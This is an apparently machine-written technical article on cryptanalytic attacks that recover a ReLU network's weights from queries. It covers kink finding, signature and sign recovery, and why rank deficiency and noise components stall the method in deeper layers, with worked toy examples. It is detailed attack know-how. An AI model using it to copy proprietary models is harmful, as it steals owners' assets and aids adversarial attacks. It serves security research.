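# Why recovering a neural network's weights from queries gets harder with depth: rank deficiency and noise

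## How can a network's weights be recovered from its answers alone?

In model extraction, an attacker who can query a machine-learning model but cannot inspect its internals tries to copy it using its outputs. Often the attacker trains another model on those outputs until it performs about as well as the original. A more ambitious attack tries to compute the original's parameters, the weights and biases set by training, by solving equations based on the outputs.

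In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) give two reasons for owners to keep a model's weights private: a trained model is a competitive asset, and anyone who holds the weights can more easily craft inputs that fool the model or extract private training data from it. They also argue that extraction is a cryptanalysis problem. A neural network resembles a block cipher, which scrambles a message in repeated rounds of linear mixing followed by a small nonlinear step. The weights correspond to the secret key, and an attacker who picks the inputs is mounting a chosen-plaintext attack. Cipher designers needed decades to learn how to withstand such attacks, and neural networks are not designed to withstand them.

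The method that grew out of this analogy recovers one layer, removes it, and repeats the process on the next. On a network with a single hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters, Carlini and his co-authors needed roughly three million queries and less than an hour, and their copy agreed with the original to within $2^{-25}$ on every input in the test region. For years, the method stalled at around three hidden layers. Its difficulties with deeper networks come from how it recovers the layers it can.

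### The network, the attacker and the goal

A fully connected network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix $A^{(i)}$ and adds a bias vector $b^{(i)}$. Each row of the matrix, together with one entry of the bias vector, makes up one neuron. A hidden layer then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, to every entry, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer has no ReLU. With $r$ hidden layers the network computes

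$$f(x)=A^{(r+1)}\,\sigma\big(A^{(r)}\cdots\sigma(A^{(1)}x+b^{(1)})\cdots+b^{(r)}\big)+b^{(r+1)}.$$

A string of widths describes the architecture: 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output number.

Carlini and colleagues make several assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker knows the architecture, may submit any vector of real numbers (not just plausible images), and receives the network's full numerical output before any softmax or rounding. This last condition defines the raw-output setting, as opposed to the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted class. They also assume that the network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so that the attacker can learn from tiny differences between two outputs. The only assumption they regarded as fundamental is that the activation function is a ReLU or another piecewise-linear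 function.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the requirement that the attacker know the layer widths. Their attacker guesses a layer's width, runs part of the attack and looks for signs that the guess was wrong. If the guess is too large by $m$ neurons, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly $m$ zeros. The requirement for high numerical precision is harder to remove. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) treats these attacks as inapplicable to its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic.

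What counts as success? The attacker can't hope for the original matrices, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer changes nothing as long as the columns of the next weight matrix follow the same order. Nor does it matter if one neuron's weights and bias grow by a positive factor while the next layer's weights on that neuron shrink by the same factor. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, give the short proof. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, so for a permutation matrix $P$ and a diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries, $\sigma(Ph)=P\sigma(h)$ and $\sigma(Dh)=D\sigma(h)$. Replacing

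$$A^{(i)}\to DPA^{(i)},\qquad b^{(i)}\to DPb^{(i)},\qquad A^{(i+1)}\to A^{(i+1)}P^{-1}D^{-1}$$

therefore leaves $f$ as it was. A negative factor does not pass through in this way, since $\sigma(-t)$ is not $-\sigma(t)$. So the attacker may lose the size of each neuron's weights but not their sign.

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of parameter settings that the function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling. They also construct an open set of networks with no superfluous neurons in which the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. Carlini and his co-authors had earlier seen something similar. Their extracted networks matched the original to $2^{-45}$ on nearly all inputs, but they could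 not align the two sets of weights, and they suspected that further equivalences existed.

It therefore makes sense to judge an attack by the function it recovers. Carlini and colleagues call two networks $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of that set. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition but divides the difference by the size of the true output.

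### Flat pieces and kinks

The whole attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. At an input $x$, the neurons with a positive value before the ReLU are called active, and the set of active neurons is the activation pattern. The ReLU multiplies the value of an active neuron by 1 and that of an inactive neuron by 0. As long as the pattern stays the same, the ReLUs of layer $i$ therefore act as a fixed diagonal matrix $I_x^{(i)}$ of zeros and ones, and the network reduces to a chain of matrix products and additions, which is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant).

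Write $F^{(i)}(x)$ for the output of the first $i$ layers. Near $x$ it takes the form $F^{(i)}(x')=\Gamma_x^{(i)}x'+\gamma_x^{(i)}$, where

$$\Gamma_x^{(i)}=I_x^{(i)}A^{(i)}\,I_x^{(i-1)}A^{(i-1)}\cdots I_x^{(1)}A^{(1)}.$$

The matrix $\Gamma_x^{(i)}$ is the local linear map from a small change in the input $x$ to the resulting change in the outputs of layer $i$. An attacker who has recovered the first $i$ layers can compute it for any $x$ without querying the network.

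The input space thus divides into regions, one or more for each activation pattern, and $f$ has a constant slope inside each region. On the border between two regions, some neuron's value before the ReLU passes through zero. An input where this value is zero is called a critical point of that neuron, and $f$ generally has a kink there because the slope includes the neuron's contribution on only one side.

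The critical points of a first-layer neuron form a hyperplane, $A^{(1)}_k\cdot x+b^{(1)}_k=0$. A second-layer neuron takes $F^{(1)}(x)$ as input, and the local linear map of layer 1 changes whenever a first-layer neuron switches on or off. Its critical points therefore form a surface made of flat pieces, which bends wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. In deeper layers, each neuron's surface bends where it crosses the surfaces of neurons in any earlier layer. An attacker who finds a kink doesn't know which neuron's surface it lies on.

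### What one kink gives away

Suppose $x$ is a critical point of neuron $k$ in layer $i$ and of no other neuron. The attacker queries the network at $x$ and at two points a small step away on either side, in some direction $\Delta$, and forms the second difference

$$\partial^2_\Delta f(x)=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)\Big).$$

This is zero for any affine function because the forward and backward steps cancel, so any nonzero value must come from the neuron that is switching.

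To see what survives, split $f$ near $x$ into two parts. All neurons except neuron $k$ keep their state if $\epsilon$ is small enough. The later layers then act as a fixed affine map, and the output of neuron $k$ reaches the final answer multiplied by some constant $c$, the combined weight of all active paths from that neuron to the output. The remainder of $f$ is affine. Hence, for a small step $d$,

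$$f(x+d)=\text{(affine in } d)+c\,\sigma\big(A^{(i)}_k\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}d\big).$$

No constant appears inside the ReLU, since the neuron's value at $x$ is zero. Now put in $d=\epsilon\Delta$ and $d=-\epsilon\Delta$. Writing $a=A^{(i)}_k\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta$, the neuron contributes $c\,(\sigma(\epsilon a)+\sigma(-\epsilon a))$. One of the two terms is always zero and the other is $\epsilon|a|$, so the sum is $c\,\epsilon|a|$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives

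$$\partial^2_\Delta f(x)=c\,\big|A^{(i)}_k\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta\big|.$$

The attacker measures the left side. On the right, the attacker already knows $\Delta$, and knows $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$ from having recovered the earlier layers. The unknowns are the neuron's row of weights $A^{(i)}_k$ and the constant $c$.

Two nuisances remain before this becomes a linear system. The constant $c$ drops out if the attacker divides by the second difference in one reference direction $\Delta_0$. The absolute value goes with one further measurement, along $\Delta+\Delta_0$. If $A^{(i)}_k\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta$ and $A^{(i)}_k\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta_0$ have the same sign, the second difference along the summed direction equals the sum of the two separate ones, and if they have opposite signs it falls short in magnitude. The attacker thereby learns the sign of every measurement relative to the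 first. With directions $\Delta_0,\Delta_1,\Delta_2,\dots$ and the signed ratios $1,y_1,y_2,\dots$ the system reads

$$\big(\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta_m\big)\cdot w=y_m,\qquad m=0,1,2,\dots\quad(y_0=1),$$

and its solution $w$ is a multiple of $A^{(i)}_k$. That multiple may be negative, because $A^{(i)}_k$ and $-A^{(i)}_k$ produce identical second differences. A row of incoming weights known up to one unknown factor and sign is the neuron's signature.

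The calculation is especially easy for the first layer. There is no earlier layer, so the local linear map is the identity, and steps along the coordinate axes reveal the weights one at a time. In deeper layers, the attacker can no longer freely change a single neuron of the previous layer, so they use random input directions and separate the effects with the system above.

Abad and colleagues reach the same result from networks with several outputs. If two neighbouring regions differ only in the state of one neuron, their slope matrices differ by a rank-one matrix, a column vector times a row vector. The row vector is $A^{(i)}_k\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$, up to a factor, and each output gives a separate measurement of it from the same queries.

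### The 2020 procedure, layer by layer

To recover the weights of a given layer, called the target layer, the attacker first searches for kinks. Carlini and colleagues draw a random line through the input space and compare the slope of $f$ along it at two points. If the slopes differ, at least one kink lies between the points. Bisection would find it, but takes about one query for each additional bit of precision. Because $f$ is linear between kinks, the attacker can instead extend the two tangent lines until they meet and query $f$ at that point. If the answer matches the value predicted by the lines, there is one kink and the attacker now has its position. If not, there are several, and the attacker divides the interval and tries again. In principle, several kinks can pass this test as if they were one, but Carlini and colleagues describe this as a pathological case that did not arise in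 practice.

The attacker can easily discard any of these critical points that come from already recovered layers, by computing where the known neurons cross zero. The rest belong to the target layer or to later ones. The attacker can't yet tell which, so they treat each one as a critical point of the target layer, measure the second differences and solve the system.

The signature recovered at $x$ is usually partial, such as $(\cdot,a_2,a_3,\cdot,a_5)$, with gaps where neurons of the previous layer are inactive. An inactive neuron outputs zero at $x$ and everywhere nearby, so the weight on it has no measurable effect there. By the 2020 paper's estimate, this hides about half of the entries on average.

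Other critical points of the same neuron lie in regions with other activation patterns, where different weights are visible. The attacker can merge two partial signatures if their shared entries are equal up to one common factor. For example, $(\lambda a,\lambda b,\cdot,\lambda d,\cdot)$ and $(\mu a,\mu b,\cdot,\cdot,\mu e)$ both have the ratio $a:b$ in their first two places, so they merge into $(a,b,\cdot,d,e)$. This works even if no input makes all four of the corresponding neurons active together. A mismatch means that the two points belong to different neurons, and different neurons will hardly ever match on a large overlap.

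Real measurements never match exactly, so Carlini and colleagues build a graph with one vertex for each partial signature and join two vertices when enough of their entries agree to within $10^{-5}$. The attack treats the partial signatures in each connected component as belonging to one neuron and merges them. For each pair of entries, it takes the median of the observed ratios, or calculates the ratio through a third entry when that is more reliable.

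Components also help identify which critical points belong to the target layer. A point from a later layer goes into a system that describes the wrong layer, and Carlini and colleagues expected the resulting vector to look random and so match no other. They collect enough points to have at least two for every neuron, keep the vectors that recur and discard the rest. As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, a component built from more than two critical points counts as a neuron of the target layer, and the search continues until the number of such components equals the layer's width. Shen and colleagues sort the components by size and keep as many of the largest as the layer has neurons. Both versions rely on knowing the layer's width from the architecture. For deep networks, the expectation that later layers give random results turned out to be wrong.

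Random lines tend to leave gaps in some signatures even after many merges, so the attacker fills these with a targeted search. Starting from a known critical point of the neuron, the attacker moves along its surface of critical points until a neuron in an earlier layer switches on or off, which bends the surface. The attacker then uses a few queries to find where the surface continues beyond the bend, and measures again there. Because the attacker already knows the earlier layers, they can compute which direction leads to the previous-layer neurons whose weights are still missing.

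The bias then takes almost no extra work to recover. At any critical point $x$ of the neuron, $A^{(i)}_k\cdot F^{(i-1)}(x)+b^{(i)}_k=0$. Substituting the signature for $A^{(i)}_k$ and solving for $b^{(i)}_k$ gives the bias multiplied by the same unknown factor.

The attacker must still determine on which side of its critical points each neuron is active, a step called sign recovery. The 2020 attack could do this efficiently only in networks that narrow steadily from layer to layer, and otherwise tried every combination of signs. Once the signs are found, the layer is known and the attacker repeats the procedure on the next one. Each neuron's weights are still known only up to a positive factor, but this does not matter. If they come out too large by some factor, the next layer's weights on that neuron's output come out smaller by the same factor. The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker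 can find its weights by solving a linear system built from earlier queries.

Later attacks have kept the same basic steps. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concerns a defence that changes how similar a network's weights are, but it still starts from kinks on a line and groups of partial signatures.

### A network small enough to do by hand

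Liu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a 2-3-2-1 network, which is large enough to show most of the procedure. For an input $(x_1,x_2)$ its first layer computes

$$h_1=\sigma(x_1+x_2+1),\quad h_2=\sigma(x_1-x_2-2),\quad h_3=\sigma(0.5x_1+2x_2-5),$$

its second layer

$$g_1=\sigma(2h_1-4h_2-h_3-2),\quad g_2=\sigma(-3h_1+4h_2+5h_3-3),$$

and the output is $f=g_1-g_2+3$. That makes 20 parameters. With five hidden neurons, each free to change its scale, 15 independent numbers are left for an attacker to find.

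The paper's worked example gives a slope of $(2.5,4)$ at the input $(2,2)$, where the network returns 11. This is wrong because the third neuron in the first layer is exactly zero at that input, so the input lies on a kink and has no single slope. The slope is $(2,2)$ on the side where that neuron is inactive and $(1.5,0)$ on the other side. Reading the weight $-1$ in the second layer as $+1$ produces the printed slope.

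Suppose the attacker already has the first layer and wants the row $(2,-4,-1)$ of the first neuron in the second. The line $x_2=0$ is a cleaner place to start. At $x_1=3$ the network returns 5 and the output has slope $-2$. At $x_1=5$ it returns 3 and the slope is zero. The two tangents meet at $x_1=4$ at height 3, and a query at $(4,0)$ also returns 3, so $(4,0)$ is a critical point. The known first layer gives $h_1=5$ and $h_2=2$ there, while the third neuron has the value $-3$ before its ReLU and is inactive, so the kink can't come from layer 1.

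With $\epsilon=0.1$, two queries per direction give these second differences:

| Direction $\Delta$ | $f$ after a step forward | $f$ after a step back | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| $(0,1)$ | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6 |
| $(1,1)$ | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4 |

The third direction is the sum of the first two, and its value is 4. Equal signs would have given 8, so the first two measurements have opposite signs, and the signed ratios are $1$ and $-3$.

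For the left side of the system the attacker needs the local linear map of layer 1 at $(4,0)$. Its rows are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and, for the inactive neuron, $(0,0)$. The first direction becomes $(1,1,0)$ and the second $(1,-1,0)$, which yields

$$w_1+w_2=1,\qquad w_1-w_2=-3.$$

So $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=2$, but $w_3$ is unconstrained. The partial signature is $(-1,2,\cdot)$, which matches the first two entries of the true row $(2,-4,-1)$ multiplied by $-\tfrac12$.

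To find the third weight the attacker follows the kink. From $(4,0)$ it runs in a straight line to $(1,-1)$, where the second first-layer neuron switches off and the line bends. It continues to $(-\tfrac{10}{3},\tfrac{10}{3})$, where the third neuron switches on, bends again and goes straight up. The middle stretch is useless, since only $h_1$ is active there and a single weight has no ratio to anything. On the last stretch, at $(-\tfrac{10}{3},4)$, the second differences along the two axes are $1.5$ and $0$. The local linear map now has the rows $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0.5,2)$, so the equations are

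$$w_1+0.5\,w_3=1,\qquad w_1+2\,w_3=0,$$

with the solution $(\tfrac43,\cdot,-\tfrac23)$. Multiplying by $-\tfrac34$ brings the first entry to $-1$, and the two partial signatures merge into $(-1,2,\tfrac12)$. In this toy case they share only one entry, which fixes the factor but can't test whether the two points belong to the same neuron. Having followed the kink from one point to the other, the attacker knows that they do. Wider layers offer larger overlaps, and there the test has teeth.

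The point $(4,0)$ gives the bias. There $h=(5,2,0)$, so $-5+4+b=0$ and $b=1$, which is again $-\tfrac12$ times the true value, $-2$. Sign recovery still has to flip the signs, giving the row $(1,-2,-\tfrac12)$ and bias $-1$. These weights and bias are half the original ones, so when the attacker solves for the output layer, its weight on this neuron comes out as 2 instead of 1, and the network computes the same function.

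This calculation assumed that the attacker had recovered the first layer exactly. The queries in the table supplied only the right-hand sides of the equations, $1$ and $-3$, while the coefficients on the left came from the attacker's copy of layer 1. If that copy had held $(1,-1.01)$ instead of $(1,-1)$, the same queries would have given about $(-0.99,1.99,\cdot)$. Both weights would have been slightly wrong, and nothing in the equations would have shown the error. For layer $i$, the coefficients come from $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$, a product of $i-1$ recovered weight matrices and $i-1$ activation masks. The attacker must also compute the masks from the recovered weights, biases and signs of layers 1 to $i-1$.

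## How deep did the first attacks get, and which step stopped them?

The deepest network that Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2020 had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters. Their 100,000-parameter network, a classifier for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, had only one. Sorted by depth, their main results were:

| Architecture | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case error |
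|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 1 | 25,120 | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 210 | $2^{16.0}$ | $2^{-38.0}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 420 | $2^{17.1}$ | $2^{-38.7}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | $2^{18.5}$ | $2^{-40.4}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | $2^{17.8}$ | $2^{-23.4}$ |

The network with three hidden layers took about 230,000 queries to copy, fewer than either network with one hidden layer, so the number of queries was not the problem. The copy was very accurate, but much less so than the copies of networks with two hidden layers. A single example can't show whether depth was the reason. The attack was a large advance for 2020. A rival attack by David Rolnick and Konrad Körding, published the same year, needed 64 times as many queries on the 10-10-10-1 network and failed on 10-20-20-1 in ten attempts.

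### Why signs took the blame

In 2020, sign recovery seemed to be the step that stopped the attack from working on larger and deeper networks. Unless the network narrowed quickly enough, Carlini and colleagues had to guess the signs of a whole layer at once and test the guess against the next layer.

To test a guess, the attacker takes several critical points of one neuron in the next layer and computes the output $h$ that the guessed layer would produce at each of them. The attacker then looks for a single weight vector $w$ and bias $b$ such that $w\cdot h+b=0$ at every point. Such a solution exists for the right guess and almost certainly for no other. The attacker can reuse the same critical points for every guess, so this takes few queries. But a layer of $d$ neurons has $2^d$ possible sign combinations, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about $3\times10^{38}$ for 128.

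*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) later timed this search on a laptop processor. For a layer of 20 neurons, the sign search took a little over three minutes and recovering the signatures took about half a minute. For a layer of 30 neurons, the estimate for the sign search was roughly 62 days, while recovering the signatures took 42 seconds. At these sizes, the signs therefore appeared to be the obstacle.

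### Signs in eight layers, with the signatures supplied

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023, presented at Eurocrypt 2024), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues set out to remove the exponential search. They identified two main obstacles to attacking deeper and larger networks, which were recovering signs and handling expansive networks, where some inner layer has more neurons than inputs.

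Their most general method finds the sign of one neuron at a time. Starting at a critical point of the neuron, the attacker takes a small step in the direction that changes the neuron's value most, then the opposite step, and compares how much the output changes. The side with the larger change is usually the active one. Other neurons also affect the output and can make the comparison wrong at any one point, so the attacker repeats it at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. The amount of computation grows only polynomially with the width of the layer.

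The test network classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. It had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.25 million parameters. An exhaustive search would have had $2^{256}$ combinations of signs to consider in each hidden layer. The voting method got 2,038 of the 2,048 signs right, and all ten mistakes were among the close votes that an attacker would know to recheck. Two algebraic methods found every sign in the layers they suited, one in the first two hidden layers and the other in the last. The often-repeated figure of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer is a projection from about four minutes for one neuron, assuming each neuron in a layer has its own core.

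Canales-Martínez and colleagues explicitly assumed that the attacker already has the signature of every neuron, so their experiment did not extract the network. It showed that an attacker can find signs quickly even in the seventh or eighth hidden layer if the weights are already correct up to a factor. It did not test whether the 2020 method could recover those weights at that depth. They still described the result as the first polynomial-time algorithm for extracting a network's parameters. That description holds only if signature recovery keeps working in deep layers, which no experiment had shown at the time.

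Canales-Martínez and colleagues computed the rank of the local linear map, which is the number of independent directions in which small input changes can still move a layer's outputs. Although each layer had 256 neurons, the average rank fell from 127 after the first hidden layer to 68 after the fourth and stayed there. They discussed this as a difficulty for sign recovery, but the equations for the signatures depend on the same matrix, so the low rank could also make signatures harder to recover.

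### Timing both steps together

Foerster and her co-authors, at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, combined the signature code from 2020 with the newer sign code in a single program. When they ran the two original programs separately, recovering the signs seemed to take longer than recovering the signatures, but in the combined program it was faster. For the second layer of a 100-50-50-1 network, the signatures took 207 seconds and the signs took 20. The polynomial-time sign method had therefore removed the sign bottleneck before Foerster and her colleagues improved on it.

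Foerster and colleagues' own changes cut the 20 seconds to under two, mainly by taking far fewer votes per neuron. This hardly shortened the whole attack, because sign recovery was already a small part of it. In their smallest network, sign recovery became 16 times faster, but the whole attack became only 1 percent faster. Sign recovery was also not yet fully reliable, since some signs remained uncertain however many critical points they tried. In the final version of their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, they stress that signature recovery can take very long in larger networks, so researchers should time the whole attack, not just sign recovery.

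They also argued that some earlier claims of progress came from unfair comparisons. Researchers had compared networks trained on real datasets with networks trained on random data, and networks of different sizes or depths with one another. They had also ignored chance, which enters twice: in the training of the target network, and in the attacker's random search for critical points. A random seed fixes the chance element in each case, so Foerster and colleagues trained networks with two different seeds and typically attacked each with four. They recorded times and query counts for each layer separately. Their timings for recovering the signatures of the second layer show how much each factor matters:

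| What changes | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Random data, 784-64-64-1: 135 s | MNIST, same architecture and training seed: 4,650 s |
| Training seed | MNIST, 784-64-64-1: 496 s | Same architecture, other seed: 4,650 s |
| Attack seed | MNIST, 784-16-16-16-1: 54 s | Same network, other seeds: over 1,000 s |
| Depth | MNIST, two hidden layers of 16: 19 s | MNIST, eight hidden layers of 16: 470 s |

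Two attacks could therefore differ thirtyfold in speed just because one targeted a network trained on random data and the other a network trained on MNIST. Foerster and colleagues attribute this gap to the many near-zero weights and rarely active neurons in networks trained on real images. An attacker has trouble finding the critical points of a neuron that is almost never active. Foerster and colleagues describe all the networks in the 2020 experiments as trained on random data, although Carlini and colleagues say they trained the 100,000-parameter one on MNIST. The deeper 2020 networks had 10 to 80 inputs, so they can't have been standard MNIST classifiers, which take 784 pixels.

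The attack seed also affected correctness. The 54-second run recovered all 16 neurons correctly, while the three slower runs on the same network got 4, 5 and 10 of them wrong. Reporting only one of these runs can therefore give a misleading picture of the attack's speed and accuracy.

In an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, recovering the second layer's signatures took half an hour on average. Recovering the third layer's signatures took 19 hours in the only run reported, and recovering its signs took half a second. These times exclude a step that makes the recovered weights more precise, which can take up to 33 times as long as signature recovery on MNIST networks.

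Foerster and colleagues then attacked an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, written 784-16$^{(8)}$-1. The second layer took about eight minutes. After 36 hours on each, they had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. The output layer, which has no ReLU, took a hundredth of a second.

Sign recovery can't explain this, because the attack never reached that step for those layers. Expansion can't explain it either, since no layer has more neurons than inputs. Errors inherited from earlier layers are an unlikely cause, at least for the eighth layer. The attack had not recovered the fourth layer, so Foerster and colleagues presumably supplied the true earlier layers when they attacked the eighth. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from one network with one training seed, and a run that reaches its time limit might have finished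 with another day or week.

### Slow or incomplete?

Foerster and colleagues attributed the failure to limited search time, because the critical points needed to fill the gaps in a signature become harder to find with depth. If they are right, better search and more computing power would eventually recover the deeper layers.

In the first version of their paper, in June 2025, Liu and colleagues argued instead that the method is incomplete because it ignores problems that hardly matter in shallow networks but become decisive in deep ones. They checked how often the 2020 equations have a unique solution in an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The solution was unique at only about 6 percent of the fourth layer's critical points, and even less often in deeper layers. At the remaining points, many weight vectors fit the measurements, and the one the attacker calculates is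 generally wrong.

More time does little to fix this. If the attacker measures in further directions at the same critical point, the new equations add no information. New critical points help a little, because a few have unique solutions, but most add more wrong vectors. The attacker then has to pick out the correct vectors using a rule that Liu and colleagues found to be valid only for shallow networks. This would explain why the attack got a partial result in the fourth layer and nothing in the eighth. That explanation is an inference, because Liu and colleagues measured a narrower network and did not re-examine the run that stopped after 36 hours.

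They knew of one apparent exception, a fourth layer recovered in work on the hard-label setting. They attributed that success to the layer being much narrower than the one feeding it (strongly contractive), which kept the usual problems from arising.

Liu and colleagues identified two failures in signature recovery. The first is rank deficiency, where the attacker has fewer independent equations than unknown weights. The second is that partial signatures from a later layer can agree with one another and be mistaken for a neuron of the target layer. The researchers treated numerical precision as a further difficulty, because small inaccuracies in the recovered earlier layers distort the equations for the next one.

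Researchers have used the word "noise" for both of the last two problems. Carlini and colleagues used noisy gradients to mean the limits of floating-point arithmetic, whereas Liu and colleagues call the false neurons from later layers noise components. Noise components would appear even if the attacker computed with perfect precision and knew every layer before the target exactly. Exact arithmetic would remove numerical error, including the inaccuracies inherited from those earlier layers. An experiment that supplies the true earlier layers can therefore reveal rank deficiency and noise components, but only an end-to-end attack, in which the attacker relies on their own earlier results, can show how much damage inherited numerical error does.

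## Why do the equations for a neuron's weights run short of rank in deeper layers?

Even the small 2-3-2-1 network has points where the attacker runs out of equations. At the input $(10,3)$ all three first-layer neurons are active, with outputs 14, 5 and 6. The first neuron of the second layer has the value $2\cdot14-4\cdot5-6-2=0$, so this is one of its critical points. The second differences there are 2.5 along $(1,0)$, 4 along $(0,1)$ and 1.5 along $(1,1)$. The last is smaller than the sum of the other two, so the first two measurements have opposite signs, and their signed ratios are $1$ and $-1.6$. The local linear map has the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0.5,2)$, which gives

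$$w_1+w_2+0.5\,w_3=1,\qquad w_1-w_2+2\,w_3=-1.6.$$

Dividing the true row $(2,-4,-1)$ by $-2.5$ gives $(-0.8,1.6,0.4)$, which solves both equations. So does $(-0.8,1.6,0.4)+t\,(-5,3,4)$ for any number $t$. Measuring along $(1,1)$ gives $2w_1+2.5w_3=-0.6$, the sum of the first two equations. Every other direction in the plane is a combination of the two axes, so no further query at this point narrows the choice.

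The shortage arises here because the network has only two inputs. An earlier layer can cause the same shortage even in an image classifier, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs. If we add a layer in front of the small network and only two of the new neurons are active at some input, with outputs 10 and 3, then small input changes reach the rest of the network only through those two numbers, however many inputs the attacker can vary. Three neurons are active in the next layer, so the attacker again has two independent equations for three unknown weights. Liu and colleagues use the same configuration, two active neurons followed by three, to illustrate rank deficiency.

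### Why one quiet layer is enough

Let layer $i$ be the target layer, and let $s_k$ be the number of active neurons in layer $k$ at the critical point $x$. Shen and colleagues write the equations as $HV=T$, where $V$ holds $s_{i-1}$ unknown weights, one for each previous-layer neuron with a nonzero output. Each row of $H$ is the local linear map $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$ applied to one input direction, so the rank of $H$ cannot exceed the rank of $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$.

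That map is a product of weight matrices and activation masks, and the rank of a product is never greater than the rank of any factor. The activation mask $I_x^{(k)}$ is a diagonal matrix with $s_k$ ones, so its rank is $s_k$. With $d_0$ inputs, this gives

$$\operatorname{rank}\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\le\min(d_0,\,s_1,\,s_2,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

The solution is unique only if the rank equals $s_{i-1}$, which is impossible if any earlier layer has fewer active neurons than layer $i-1$. For example, if only two neurons are active in an earlier layer, the outputs of a later layer with 50 active neurons still vary in only two independent ways. If the weight matrices have no special structure, the rank equals the bound, so it is less than $s_{i-1}$ only when an earlier layer has too few active neurons or there are too few inputs.

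Recovering the second layer involves only one mask, so the rank is $s_1$ as long as the network has enough inputs. In an ordinary image classifier, the problem therefore first appears in the third layer.

Reading more of a network's outputs does not raise the rank of the equations. Abad and colleagues show that all the outputs measure the same row vector, so the extra readings only improve precision.

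### Missing weights and unstable equations

Rank deficiency is a different problem from the gaps that inactive neurons of layer $i-1$ leave in a partial signature. The attacker knows where those gaps are, and the other weights can still be correct, as they were at $(4,0)$ in the small network. At $(10,3)$ the equations include all three weights but are rank deficient, so the attacker can't determine any of them. Abad and colleagues consider rank deficiency the more severe problem because it can prevent the attacker from recovering a signature at all.

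They first require a rank equal to the full width of layer $i-1$, which is more than the attacker needs. If all layers have the same width, a single inactive neuron in any layer before $i-1$ would violate that requirement. They later remove the columns for inactive neurons, which reduces the required rank to $s_{i-1}$, as given above. Inactive neurons in layer $i-1$ therefore leave more gaps in the signature, but they also reduce the number of unknowns, which makes a unique solution more likely.

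Ill-conditioning is a separate problem. An ill-conditioned system has full rank and a unique solution, but some of its equations are so nearly dependent that a tiny error in the measurements or coefficients changes the solution a great deal. More precise arithmetic helps with such a system, but not with the two equations at $(10,3)$, which would have a whole line of solutions even if the attacker knew every number in them exactly.

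### Why a solver still returns an answer

When a system has many solutions, standard least-squares software usually returns the shortest one, the vector with the smallest sum of squares. At $(10,3)$ that is $(0.24,\,0.976,\,-0.432)$. It satisfies both equations exactly, so the quality of the fit doesn't show that it is wrong. In the true row the second weight is $-2$ times the first, but in this solution it is about 4 times the first.

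The shortest solution is wrong because it leaves out part of the true weight vector. If a vector $n$ satisfies $n\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta=0$ for every direction $\Delta$, adding $n$ to a solution gives another solution. At $(10,3)$, $n=(-5,3,4)$ is such a vector. The measurements don't determine how much of $n$ is in the true weight vector, and the solver sets that amount to zero, which is right only if the true amount is also zero.

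Rounding can hide the rank deficiency. Suppose the attacker adds the redundant equation for $(1,1)$, but a rounding error $\eta$ changes the coefficient of $w_3$ from 2.5 to $2.5+\eta$, and a measurement error $\delta$ changes the right side to $-0.6+\delta$. Subtracting the first two equations from this one leaves $\eta\,w_3=\delta$. The perturbed system has full rank and a unique solution, but in that solution $w_3=\delta/\eta$, the ratio of two errors.

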